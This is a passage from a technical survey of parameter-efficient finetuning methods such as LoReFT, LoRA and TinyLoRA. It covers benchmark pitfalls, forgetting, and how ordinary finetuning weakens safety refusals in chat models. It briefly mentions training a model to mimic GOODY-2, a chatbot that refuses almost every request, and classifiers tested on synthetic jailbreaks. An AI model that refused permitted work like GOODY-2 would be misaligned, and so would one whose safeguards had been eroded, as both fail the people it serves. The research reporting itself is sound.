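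Wu and colleagues avoided tuning LoReFT on the test questions. They set aside 300 problems from GSM8K's training set, chose the settings that worked best for LLaMA-7B on those problems, and reused them for the commonsense tests and for LLaMA-13B, changing only the number of passes over the training data. For instruction following, they tuned on a different dataset with a different judge. They note that some earlier studies may have tuned on test sets, which would have inflated the scores copied from them. They also left out three arithmetic datasets because some of those datasets' test questions appeared in the original training collection.

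LoReFT also trained for longer than LoRA and DoRA, making six passes over the commonsense data instead of three. When Wu and colleagues reran it with three passes and a matching number of training steps, its commonsense score on LLaMA-7B fell from 80.2 to 79.5, still above DoRA's 78.1. The same restriction lowered its arithmetic score from 42.6 to 39.3, so its disadvantage there is larger than in the main comparison.

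These checks make it unlikely that LoReFT's scores come from tuning on test data, but the copied LoRA scores may still be lower than LoRA can achieve. A poorly chosen learning rate for LoRA could account for part of the gap between the two methods. The GLUE procedure was also less strict. Wu and colleagues replaced some random seeds on two unstable tasks, and on another task they kept the best of three runs for each seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point on GLUE mean very little.

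Independent comparisons have been less favourable to LoReFT, although none is an exact replication. They include the mathematics tests by Liang and colleagues and a small single-author study, *HEFT* (Hill, 2025). Hill finetuned Llama-2 7B Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. After 20 passes over 9,427 examples, LoRA answered 85.05 per cent correctly and LoReFT 83.36 per cent. Hill's LoReFT edited only one layer, at rank 4, whereas Wu and colleagues edited every layer at rank 8 in their commonsense tests. Wu and colleagues also removed the passages from BoolQ, so their scores of around 70 per cent are not comparable with Hill's.

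Hill proposes training LoRA first, merging it into the model and then training LoReFT on top. Three passes of each gave 85.17 per cent, which Hill presents as evidence that the two methods reinforce each other. This is about four more correct answers out of 3,270 than LoRA alone gave. Hill does not report a run with only three passes of LoRA, so LoRA might have done just as well without the LoReFT stage.

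### Steering towards a concept

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can make a model work a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. It is the source of the 0-to-2 ratings that Bao and colleagues used, for the concept ($c$), the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

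which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent reply that talks only about the bridge and ignores the question therefore scores 0. A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5.

Bao and colleagues compared their trained steering vectors with the LoReFT scores from the original AxBench paper. The preference loss in the table trains the model on pairs of replies, one with the concept and one without, to favour the one with it. The ordinary loss uses only the replies with the concept.

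| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| Untrained vector (difference of means) | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| Prompt-only vector, ordinary loss | 0.758 | 0.859 |
| Prompt-only vector, preference loss | 0.803 | 0.905 |

LoReFT did far better than untrained steering vectors. It matched prompting on the smaller model but fell well short of it on the larger one. The prompt-only vectors of 2026 beat LoReFT on both models, even when trained with the ordinary loss, and have about an eighth as many parameters.

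LoReFT can vary its edit with the text, but this may not help much here, because the model has to bring up the same concept whatever the request. Hyperparameter tuning could also explain part of the gap. Bao and colleagues found that their vectors were very sensitive to the learning rate and initial strength, and they searched for good settings on three separate concepts.

Prompting still did best on Gemma-2 9B. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues' best steering vectors scored 1.102 and prompting scored 1.060; they give no LoReFT result for that model. Steering vectors were also harder to override than prompting when the user told the model to avoid the concept.

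### Variants for unreliable context and sequential tasks

Standard LoReFT applies its edit to every prompt, including prompts the model would handle well without it. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, met this problem with models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Such a model should use a document when it lacks the answer, but shouldn't believe one that contradicts something it knows. Their method, Grft, multiplies the LoReFT edit by a gate:

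$$\Phi_{\text{Grft}}(h) = h + g(h)\,\big(\Phi_{\text{LoReFT}}(h) - h\big), \qquad g(h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h + a)}}.$$

The gate $g(h)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on a trained vector $w$ and a trained number $a$. When the gate is near 0, the representation stays almost unchanged. Each training example has a label for whether the model needs correcting, and an extra loss term pushes the gate towards that label.

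Zeng and colleagues trained a rank-4 edit at one layer of Llama-2 7B Chat, using 100 questions the model could answer and 100 it couldn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model is given long documents. The documents are false for questions the model can answer without them and helpful for questions it can't.

| Method | False document | Helpful document |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 25.3 | 97.1 |
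| Full finetuning | 26.9 | 93.1 |
| LoRA | 27.4 | 89.8 |
| ReFT without the gate | 45.4 | 88.4 |
| Grft | 61.2 | 97.0 |

The ungated edit improved results on false documents but lowered them by almost 9 points on helpful ones. Adding the gate prevented nearly all of that drop. The gate's average value was above 0.7 for contradictory documents and below 0.3 for helpful ones, so it had learned roughly when to apply the edit. Training the gate without the labels worked much less well, reaching only 36.5 per cent on long false documents.

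The finetuned model is trained to point out when a false document contradicts its own answer and then give both answers, rather than simply reject the document. LoRA and full finetuning barely changed accuracy on false documents. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training examples, but unsuitable training settings could also be the cause.

Learning several tasks one after another poses a different problem, since training on a new task can destroy what the model learned from earlier ones. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, present CoRe, which gives each task its own low-rank edit and leaves the shared model frozen. Training pulls the edited representation $\Phi_t(h)$ towards a target representation $h^{*}$ for task $t$:

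$$\min_{R_t,\,W_t,\,b_t}\; \lVert h^{*} - \Phi_t(h) \rVert^2 + \lVert R_t^{\top}R_t - I \rVert^2.$$

The second term encourages $R_t$ to be orthogonal, which standard LoReFT enforces exactly. Luo and colleagues argue that orthogonality limits how far the edit can move a representation. This is a weak guarantee, because $W_t$ and $b_t$ can still grow and make the edit as large as training requires.

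Luo and colleagues tested CoRe on image classifiers, so its value for language models is still unknown. In one test the classifier learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a standard image collection, a few at a time. CoRe averaged 91.3 per cent accuracy over the sequence, compared with 90.7 for bottleneck adapters and 87.7 for ordinary finetuning. Its lead was larger on images of aircraft, where it scored 75.1 per cent and trained prompts scored 69.3, but on several other datasets a rival method did better. The comparison doesn't include LoRA.

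### Training time and stored size

Wu and colleagues took 18 minutes to finetune a model with LoReFT on 1,000 instruction examples, using one A100 data-centre graphics card with 40 GB of memory. The stored edit takes up about 1 MB, which is consistent with that run's roughly 262,000 parameters at 4 bytes each. At the same precision, the LoRA adapter in the instruction-following comparison would take up about 34 MB. The larger LoReFT edits from the commonsense and arithmetic tests, with 2.1 million parameters, would take up about 8 MB.

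Hill's BoolQ runs took 2 hours 19 minutes with LoReFT and 6 hours 52 minutes with LoRA. LoReFT edited only layer 15, which shortens the backward pass, but that should cut the computation by only about a quarter. Hill doesn't name the graphics cards, so differences in hardware or settings may explain much of the remaining gap.

A narrow change in behaviour can take even less time to train. Wu and colleagues trained a rank-4 edit at one layer of Llama-2 Chat on five replies from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every request. Training adjusted 32,772 parameters and took less than 30 seconds. They show a few sample replies in GOODY-2's style but don't report a refusal rate.

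## How closely small updates match full finetuning

Most tests of ReFT compare it with LoRA, so they don't show how far either method falls short of full finetuning. With a high enough rank and a well-chosen learning rate, LoRA usually scores as well as full finetuning on a new task when the dataset is of ordinary size. It also usually preserves more of the model's old abilities. Even when the scores are equal, the two methods change the weights differently.

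### Equal loss until the adapter fills up

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published a comparison of full finetuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, using Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. The lab tuned the learning rate separately for each condition. It trained the models for one pass over Tulu3, a collection of instructions with answers, and over part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning, and measured the loss.

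Full finetuning and high-rank LoRA had very similar losses throughout training. LoRA with lower ranks kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner for smaller ranks. After that, its loss kept falling, but more slowly. In a model with a billion parameters, high-rank LoRA did better than full finetuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which the researchers think may be chance.

They attribute this to the smaller adapters running out of capacity. Earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. Language-model data usually have a loss of about 1 bit per token, and the total loss over a first pass is an upper limit on the information needed to memorize the dataset, so an adapter with one parameter per token should have room to spare. Learning patterns that carry over to new text presumably takes less capacity than memorizing, but how much less is an open question,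 so the researchers can't yet predict exactly where a given rank will fall behind.

LoRA also did worse than full finetuning with large batches, where the program averages the gradients of many examples before each update. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, the gap between the two methods widened as the batch grew, and raising the rank didn't help. This is probably because training two matrices and multiplying them behaves differently from training the whole change directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so the gap matters mainly to people who use large batches for speed. Hugging Face's guide recommends fewer than 32 examples per batch.

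### Code and mathematics

Average loss can hide differences that matter in use, since one wrong token may stop a program from running while barely changing the loss. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested finetuned models on programming and mathematics problems. They trained Llama-2-7B with full finetuning and with LoRA on every matrix at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. The programming test was HumanEval, a set of 164 problems in which the model's program has to pass a series of checks, and the mathematics test was GSM8K.

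They also compared two kinds of training. Continued pretraining uses billions of tokens of raw text, here Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction finetuning uses a much smaller set of questions with answers. The table shows each method's best score, in per cent.

| Training data | Test | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, up to 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3 | 22.4 |
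| Mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Programming questions and answers, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics questions and answers, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 64.2 | 63.4 |

In continued pretraining, LoRA never caught up with full finetuning. After 20 billion tokens of code, it performed about as well as full finetuning had after 4 billion. In instruction finetuning, LoRA at rank 256 matched full finetuning, though it needed eight passes over the mathematics data to reach its best score and full finetuning needed four. The match on code was also less complete than it appears in the table. When the researchers sampled more varied programs and allowed several attempts at each problem, full finetuning stayed ahead until the model had 64 attempts.

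These results conflict less with those of Thinking Machines Lab than the paper's title implies. A rank-256 adapter on every matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 640 million parameters, far fewer than the 20 billion training tokens. By the capacity argument, LoRA should therefore fall behind in continued pretraining, and Thinking Machines Lab agrees that it does.

The programming results are harder to explain by limited capacity. A rank-64 adapter has about 160 million parameters, more than twice the number of tokens in that dataset, yet it scored only 41.7 per cent after four passes, against 49.8 at rank 256. Small differences in loss may produce large differences in how many programs work, or rank 64 may have trained less well for some other reason. On Tülu-v2-mix, a broad mixture of conversations and tasks, lower ranks matched full finetuning in chat quality, GSM8K and general knowledge. Developers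 finetuning a model to write code should therefore test a high rank, even when the dataset is small.

### Two errors that distort comparisons

Small updates look better than they are when the same data is used both to choose a model and to score it. GLUE and SuperGLUE keep the answers to their test questions secret, so researchers usually report scores on the validation set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* that several PEFT papers had also used this set to decide when to stop training and which version of the model to keep. The version that scores best on the validation questions may do so partly by chance, so its score tends to overstate how well it would do on new ones.

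To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues split the validation set of RTE, a small GLUE task, in half and used one half as the test set. They finetuned RoBERTa-base 20 times with each method. The table gives the average accuracy on the test half when they used each half to choose the version.

| Method | Chosen on the other half | Chosen on the test half |
|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 79.3 | 79.6 |
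| Bottleneck adapter | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| LoRA | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| BitFit | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.8 | 67.2 |

Using the same data to select and test models raised prefix tuning's score by more than 9 points, but full finetuning's by only 0.3. Prefix tuning's scores varied widely between runs, so selection could benefit more from luck. Papers that made this error include Lester and colleagues' work on prompt tuning and some work on adapters. The original LoRA and BitFit papers kept their validation and test data separate.

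Chen and colleagues then compared the methods on 12 tasks with separate validation and test sets and 10 to 20 random seeds per task. LoRA's overall average was slightly higher than that of full finetuning, 80.3 against 79.4, but only because of the three tasks with fewer than 1,000 training examples, where LoRA averaged 70.6 and full finetuning 62.7. LoRA trailed by 1.9 points on tasks with 1,000 to 10,000 examples and by 0.7 points on tasks with more than 10,000.

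Even LoRA's lead on small tasks is doubtful evidence in its favour. On COPA, full finetuning averaged 54.7 per cent, when guessing between the two options would score about 50, so it had hardly learned the task. On WSC, four of the five methods scored exactly 63.46 per cent in every run, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

An untuned learning rate, by contrast, makes LoRA look worse than it is. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, October 2026) compared LoRA with full finetuning on labelling prompts as safe or unsafe. The study used 29,095 training examples and two 400-million-parameter models with matching pretraining. One was an encoder, which reads a prompt in both directions, and the other was a decoder, which reads from left to right as chatbots do. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy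 on safe prompts and its accuracy on unsafe prompts.

The experiments used learning rates from earlier work and ran most conditions with 15 random seeds. The criterion for a match, set in advance, was that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference had to lie entirely within 2 points either way. On the encoder, full finetuning scored 84.6 and LoRA 82.6. The interval ran from 1.2 to 3.0 points, so full finetuning was ahead, but the gap could be smaller or larger than the 2-point margin. On the decoder, full finetuning led by about 2.7 points.

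The researchers then tried six learning rates for each method on the encoder, using separate validation data. Both methods did best at a quarter of the original rate, which improved full finetuning by only 0.2 points but LoRA by 3.4. With the better rates and 15 seeds again, LoRA scored 84.4 on the test set and full finetuning 84.1, a difference well within the margin. LoRA's results also varied much less between seeds than before.

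Both the original and the tuned LoRA learning rates were ten times the corresponding rates for full finetuning, so following the usual rule of thumb would not have prevented the error. The scaling factor may have contributed. Biderman and colleagues, whose work suggested the original rates, multiplied $BA$ by 2, while Alderete and colleagues multiplied it by 16. With other settings equal, the larger factor would make LoRA's first steps eight times as large at the same learning rate.

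LoRA's score also depended on the training target. When the decoder learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, LoRA's score rose by 4.0 points to 82.7, level with full finetuning at 82.6. Since the reason follows the verdict, it can only have helped during training. A fixed sentence of about the same length brought no gain, while reasons taken from other prompts with the same label kept 60 per cent of the 4.0-point gain. However, the researchers didn't tune the decoder's learning rates in the same way, and LoRA without the reasons scored 1.7 points higher at half the learning rate, so some of the gain from reasons may only have made up for poor tuning.

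Even where LoRA matches full finetuning on familiar data, it may do worse on unfamiliar prompts. At the original learning rates, the LoRA encoder scored 63.8 on a set that includes synthetic jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety measures), and the fully finetuned one scored 69.6. LoRA also wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of harmless prompts that merely look harmful, against 27.1 per cent with full finetuning. Better tuning might narrow these gaps as well. An 8-billion-parameter model given suitable instructions, but not trained for the task, flagged only 2.6 per cent of these harmless prompts, far fewer than either classifier.

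Many older comparisons also ran each method only once, which makes their results less reliable. In simulations that Alderete and colleagues cite, comparing single runs showed a false improvement about one time in ten and missed three out of four real improvements.

### Reinforcement learning with very small adapters

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training typically makes answers with above-average scores more likely. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full finetuning here even at rank 1, to within the noise in the results. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder collection. Hugging Face saw the same with the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, where a rank-1 adapter's average reward during training followed that of full finetuning over 500 steps.

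The researchers at Thinking Machines Lab had expected this from a count of bits. An episode is one attempt at a problem together with its score. If the score only records whether the answer is right, it provides at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each:

$$10{,}000 \times 32 \times 1\ \text{bit} = 320{,}000\ \text{bits}.$$

A rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits of information from the reinforcement learning run. In supervised finetuning, every token of the desired answer provides information. When episodes are thousands of tokens long, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousandth as much per token.

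The assumption of one bit per episode comes from the form of the update. For an attempt $\tau$, the algorithm computes

$$G = \mathrm{Adv}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau),$$

where the advantage $\mathrm{Adv}(\tau)$ is the attempt's score minus the average for that problem. The model wrote $\tau$ itself, so the text reveals nothing new about which answers earn a reward. Only the advantage does, and an update can't contain more information about the reward than the advantage has. For an answer that is right with probability *p*, a right-or-wrong score provides

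$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit if the model succeeds half the time, about 0.47 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and none if it always fails.

The argument doesn't cover all reinforcement learning. A finer score could provide more than one bit, and an algorithm that also trains the model to predict its surroundings could learn much more from each episode. The argument also limits only what training can learn about the reward, not how far the model's behaviour can move, since one bit could in principle switch a model between two very different ways of answering.

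If so little information is involved, much smaller adapters should work too. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested this with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of columns times rows:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

The left singular vectors $u_i$ of $W$ are orthonormal, and so are the right singular vectors $v_i$. Each term takes the input's component along $v_i$, multiplies it by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$, so the terms with the largest singular values have the strongest effect.

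TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest terms of each weight matrix and learns only how to recombine them:

$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{j} t_j P_j\Big)V^{\top}.$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the two pairs of singular vectors, $\Sigma$ holds their singular values, and each $P_j$ is a fixed random two-by-two matrix. Training changes only the numbers $t_j$. Because many weight matrices can share these numbers, the adapter can have as few as one trainable parameter.

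Reinforcement learning with TinyLoRA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 per cent by training 13 parameters, and to 95 per cent with 120. Supervised finetuning with TinyLoRA reached only 83 and 84 per cent at the same sizes. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. The training run made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and repeated this three times, for a total of 90,000 episodes. If each episode provides at most one bit, the adapter could store less than a quarter of one per cent of the bits available, so the bit count is a very loose upper limit for this task.

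The jump from 76 to 91 probably overstates what the model learned. In a second comparison by Morris and colleagues, the same untrained model scored 88.2 on GSM8K, 13 trained parameters brought it to 91.8, and full finetuning to 91.7. Much of the first gain may have come from learning to answer in the expected form. Results over six mathematics tests, including much harder ones, are more informative:

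| Trained parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average over six tests |
|---|---|
| None | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full finetuning, and training 196 gave 87 per cent. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. Llama models gained less from small updates. They needed about 500 trained parameters to reach 85 per cent on GSM8K and barely improved with fewer than five.

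The poor results for supervised finetuning also call for caution, because the model learned from existing solutions instead of its own. Training on its own text might have needed fewer parameters. Although all the experiments concern mathematics, they show that an adapter's size is a poor guide to how much it can change a model.

### How much of the old ability survives

Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of commonsense and school science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully finetuned model averaged 54.5 per cent and the rank-256 LoRA model 61.7 per cent. Training on programming questions caused more forgetting, with full finetuning averaging 41.4 per cent and rank-64 LoRA 50.9 per cent. The methods differed little after training on mathematics. After 16 passes over the mathematics questions, full finetuning averaged 55.9 per cent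 and rank-256 LoRA 56.7 per cent.

A model that changes less will forget less, so comparing how much LoRA and full finetuning forget is fair only if both have learned equally well. On the programming questions, rank-256 LoRA scored as well as full finetuning on HumanEval and still forgot less. Training with dropout or weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary full finetuning. In mathematics, full finetuning had the better tradeoff between learning and forgetting. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that LoRA protects old abilities without reducing learning.

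Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024) compared LoRA and full finetuning at equal accuracy. They finetuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and measured how well it still predicted text like its pretraining data. LoRA caused less forgetting on all six. But when they varied the learning rate on one task, LoRA at high rates caused more forgetting than full finetuning, with no matching gain in accuracy. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

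*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that plain LoRA can also cause a substantial absolute drop in performance on the model's original abilities. Its method, LaLoRA, uses sample data representing those abilities to estimate which changes would harm them, and penalizes those changes. This recovered roughly 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but slowed or limited learning of the new task.

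None of these tests asked whether the models still refused harmful requests, and commonsense questions or predictions of ordinary text can't show that.

### How the weights change

Full finetuning on large amounts of code does not make low-rank changes to a model's weights, contrary to what Hu and colleagues guessed. Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weight matrices from the finetuned ones and counted the singular directions needed to account for 90 per cent of the difference. After 250 million tokens, the number was already 10 to 100 times the usual LoRA rank, and it grew with further training.

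Full finetuning changed the weights in many directions, but this doesn't prove that the task needed so many. Nothing in full finetuning favors a low-rank change, so it may have missed one that would have worked. Small random noise also spreads over many directions. And Biderman and colleagues examined these weight changes only in continued pretraining, where LoRA did worst.

Shuttleworth and colleagues looked at the finetuned matrices themselves. Full finetuning mostly left the strongest singular vectors as they were, with slightly different singular values. LoRA added strong new ones that resembled none of the originals, which the researchers named intruder dimensions. The resemblance of two vectors is measured by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A singular vector $y_j$ of the finetuned matrix is an intruder dimension if

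$$\max_i\, \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where the $x_i$ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

In a space of many dimensions, a vector can be nearly perpendicular to each $x_i$, although it can't be exactly perpendicular to all of them because together they span the space. With 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the $x_i$ has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each one. An intruder dimension is therefore a new mixture of many old directions, and its large singular value gives it a strong effect.

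The researchers counted intruders by comparing the ten strongest singular vectors of each finetuned matrix with all the original ones, then adding up the results for the whole model. They repeated this for a range of thresholds. Fully finetuned models had almost no intruders. LoRA models based on LLaMA2-7B had intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics had none. Four variants of LoRA, including VeRA, also produced them. The LLaMA2-7B models came from Biderman and colleagues, so for that model the two papers describe the same training runs.

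Models with more intruder dimensions had forgotten more. Across training runs of RoBERTa-base at different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 (1 is perfect agreement). For LLaMA2-7B it was 0.59. The number of intruder dimensions had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task, which suggests that the model might not need them.

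They tested this by changing the strength of the top intruder in each finetuned matrix. If $\Delta W$ is the change that LoRA learned, the altered matrix is

$$W' = W + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ leaves the finetuned matrix unchanged, and $\lambda = 0$ removes the intruder. In a LLaMA2-7B model finetuned on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking the intruders with $\lambda = 0.3$ undid 33.3 per cent of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by 0.1 per cent. In a RoBERTa model, $\lambda = 0.7$ undid 33.2 per cent of the forgetting with no loss of accuracy. Strengthening the intruders increased forgetting.

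Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that intruder dimensions cause forgetting. Weakening these dimensions reduced forgetting, which supports a causal role, but two thirds of the forgetting remained in both examples. As a control, the researchers weakened one of the model's original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting increased. This rules out the possibility that weakening any strong direction would help. However, the control is an easy one to pass, because damaging part of the original model could be expected to harm its original abilities. Shrinking the whole learned change $\Delta W$ by a similar amount would be a stricter test of their explanation.

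The difference matters most when a developer finetunes one model several times. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next. Each task added intruder dimensions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full finetuning, with the worst results at low ranks. Although a single adapter may cause less forgetting than full finetuning, a chain of merged adapters causes more, so a developer with several tasks does better to keep the adapters separate and attach one at a time.

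## What ordinary finetuning does to refusals and bias

Finetuning on harmless data can make a model comply with more harmful requests, though some finetuned models refuse more than before. The effect varies with the original model, the finetuning method and how researchers measure safety. Direct comparisons give no good reason to think that LoRA is safer than full finetuning.

### The 2023 finding

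Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, finetuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. To imitate a developer who takes no safety precautions, they first removed examples that contained sensitive phrases (1,902 of Alpaca's 52,000 and 387 of Dolly's 15,000), so the models probably saw few refusals during finetuning.

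They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the model had fully complied. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5 before and after finetuning for one pass over the data.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
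| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The same model has different starting values because each dataset has its own system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation), which the researchers also used in the tests.

These results for Llama-2 come from full finetuning. Qi and colleagues also finetuned it on Alpaca with LoRA, prefix tuning and LLaMA-Adapter, a relative of prefix tuning. With the recommended settings for each method, all three PEFT methods weakened refusals more than full finetuning did. But the recommended batch size was 128 for full finetuning and 16 for the others, so the PEFT runs made eight times as many updates in one pass. In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the batch size and learning rate of full finetuning, which allows a fairer comparison:

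| Method | Batch size | Learning rate | Replies scoring 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning, recommended settings | 128 | 0.00002 | 16.1 |
| Full finetuning | 16 | 0.00002 | 23.6 |
| Full finetuning | 16 | 0.00005 | 46.4 |
| LoRA | 16 | 0.0001 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 16 | 0.01 | 26.4 |
| Prefix tuning | 16 | 0.01 | 24.8 |

At the same batch size, LoRA produced only five more fully compliant replies out of 330 than full finetuning did. Raising the learning rate of full finetuning by a factor of 2.5 made a much larger difference than switching to any of the PEFT methods.

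Longer training didn't make the models steadily less safe. After one pass over Alpaca, 31.8 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies scored 5, and after five passes 23.0 per cent did. Qi and colleagues think overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too, so the lower figure need not mean that refusals had recovered.

### Four PEFT methods on four chat models

Two models from 2023 can't show how PEFT methods differ in general. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, and have since extended it. To find out which methods developers use, they collected the configuration files of 49,982 adapters on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Of these, 48,007 (96 per cent) used LoRA, 640 used prompt tuning, 608 used prefix tuning, 448 used P-tuning and 100 used IA3. The researchers tested all of these methods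 except prefix tuning, which their software didn't support for some models.

They applied the four methods to instruction-following models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. The training data were about 20,800 examples from either UltraChat or UltraFeedback, two cleaned collections of chatbot conversations. Some runs used ordinary supervised finetuning, and others used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. They trained with one or five passes over the data, two learning rates and three repeats of each run, which produced 264 finetuned models.

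Ten of these models failed to generate text, and the researchers removed another 19 because they had become far worse at ordinary conversation. The remaining 235 each responded to the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' test. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, classified the replies, and the safety score was the percentage classified as safe.

Finetuning lowered the safety score by an average of 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant, but the four methods differed considerably. IA3 improved safety slightly but significantly, while prompt tuning and P-tuning significantly reduced it. The standard deviation of the results ranged from 3.08 points for IA3 to 10.88 for P-tuning. Taraghi and colleagues write in their summary that LoRA also improved safety significantly, but its p-value of 0.059 narrowly missed their threshold of 0.05.

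The original model mattered too:

| Model | Safety score before finetuning | Change after finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 93.9 | Small with every method |
| Gemma-7B-it | 92.1 | Significantly less safe on average |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 83.9 | Best average change; standard deviation 5.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 55.2 | Most variable; standard deviation 14.8 |

Mistral's developers state that the model has no moderation mechanism, and they mention no safety training in their technical report. Finetuning it with LoRA or IA3 often made it safer, while P-tuning caused its largest losses in safety.

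IA3 may have been stable partly because the model learned little. Four of the six training settings used a learning rate of 0.00002, which Qi and colleagues used for full finetuning, and PEFT methods usually need a higher one. In a follow-up at this rate, five passes over UltraFeedback with IA3 left the average results of a separate bias test unchanged to three decimal places. LoRA may also have trained too slowly. However, the study found no significant difference in safety between its two learning rates, though that comparison pools all four methods.

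The follow-up also varied the size of the adapters. The table shows the change in safety score, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4, 8 and 16 | +4.9 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Prompt tuning, 20, 50 and 100 vectors | −6.3 | −8.2 | −13.2 |
| P-tuning, 20, 50 and 100 vectors | −15.3 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

P-tuning reduced safety only with 20 vectors, the number used in the main experiments, so it seems premature to call it unsafe in general. Taraghi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that these settings don't overturn the broad ranking of methods. Their pairwise tests found no significant differences between adapter sizes, but this is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. With only four base models, the test can't produce a p-value below 0.125, however large the differences are.

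LoRA, by contrast, improved average safety at every rank. The results support choosing LoRA over prompt tuning when safety matters, at least for models of this size. They don't show whether LoRA is safer than full finetuning or ReFT, because the study includes neither.

### Bias on clear and ambiguous questions

Taraghi and colleagues measured bias with BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. They corrected some faulty labels and removed 200 unsuitable questions, which left 15,876. In one example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a mathematics class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at mathematics. The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the girl wants a harder class and the boy is afraid of failing, so the correct answer becomes "the boy".

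Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score measures whether a model's choices favour the stereotype. For questions with a clear answer, it is

$$\text{bias} = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{answered}}} - 1,$$

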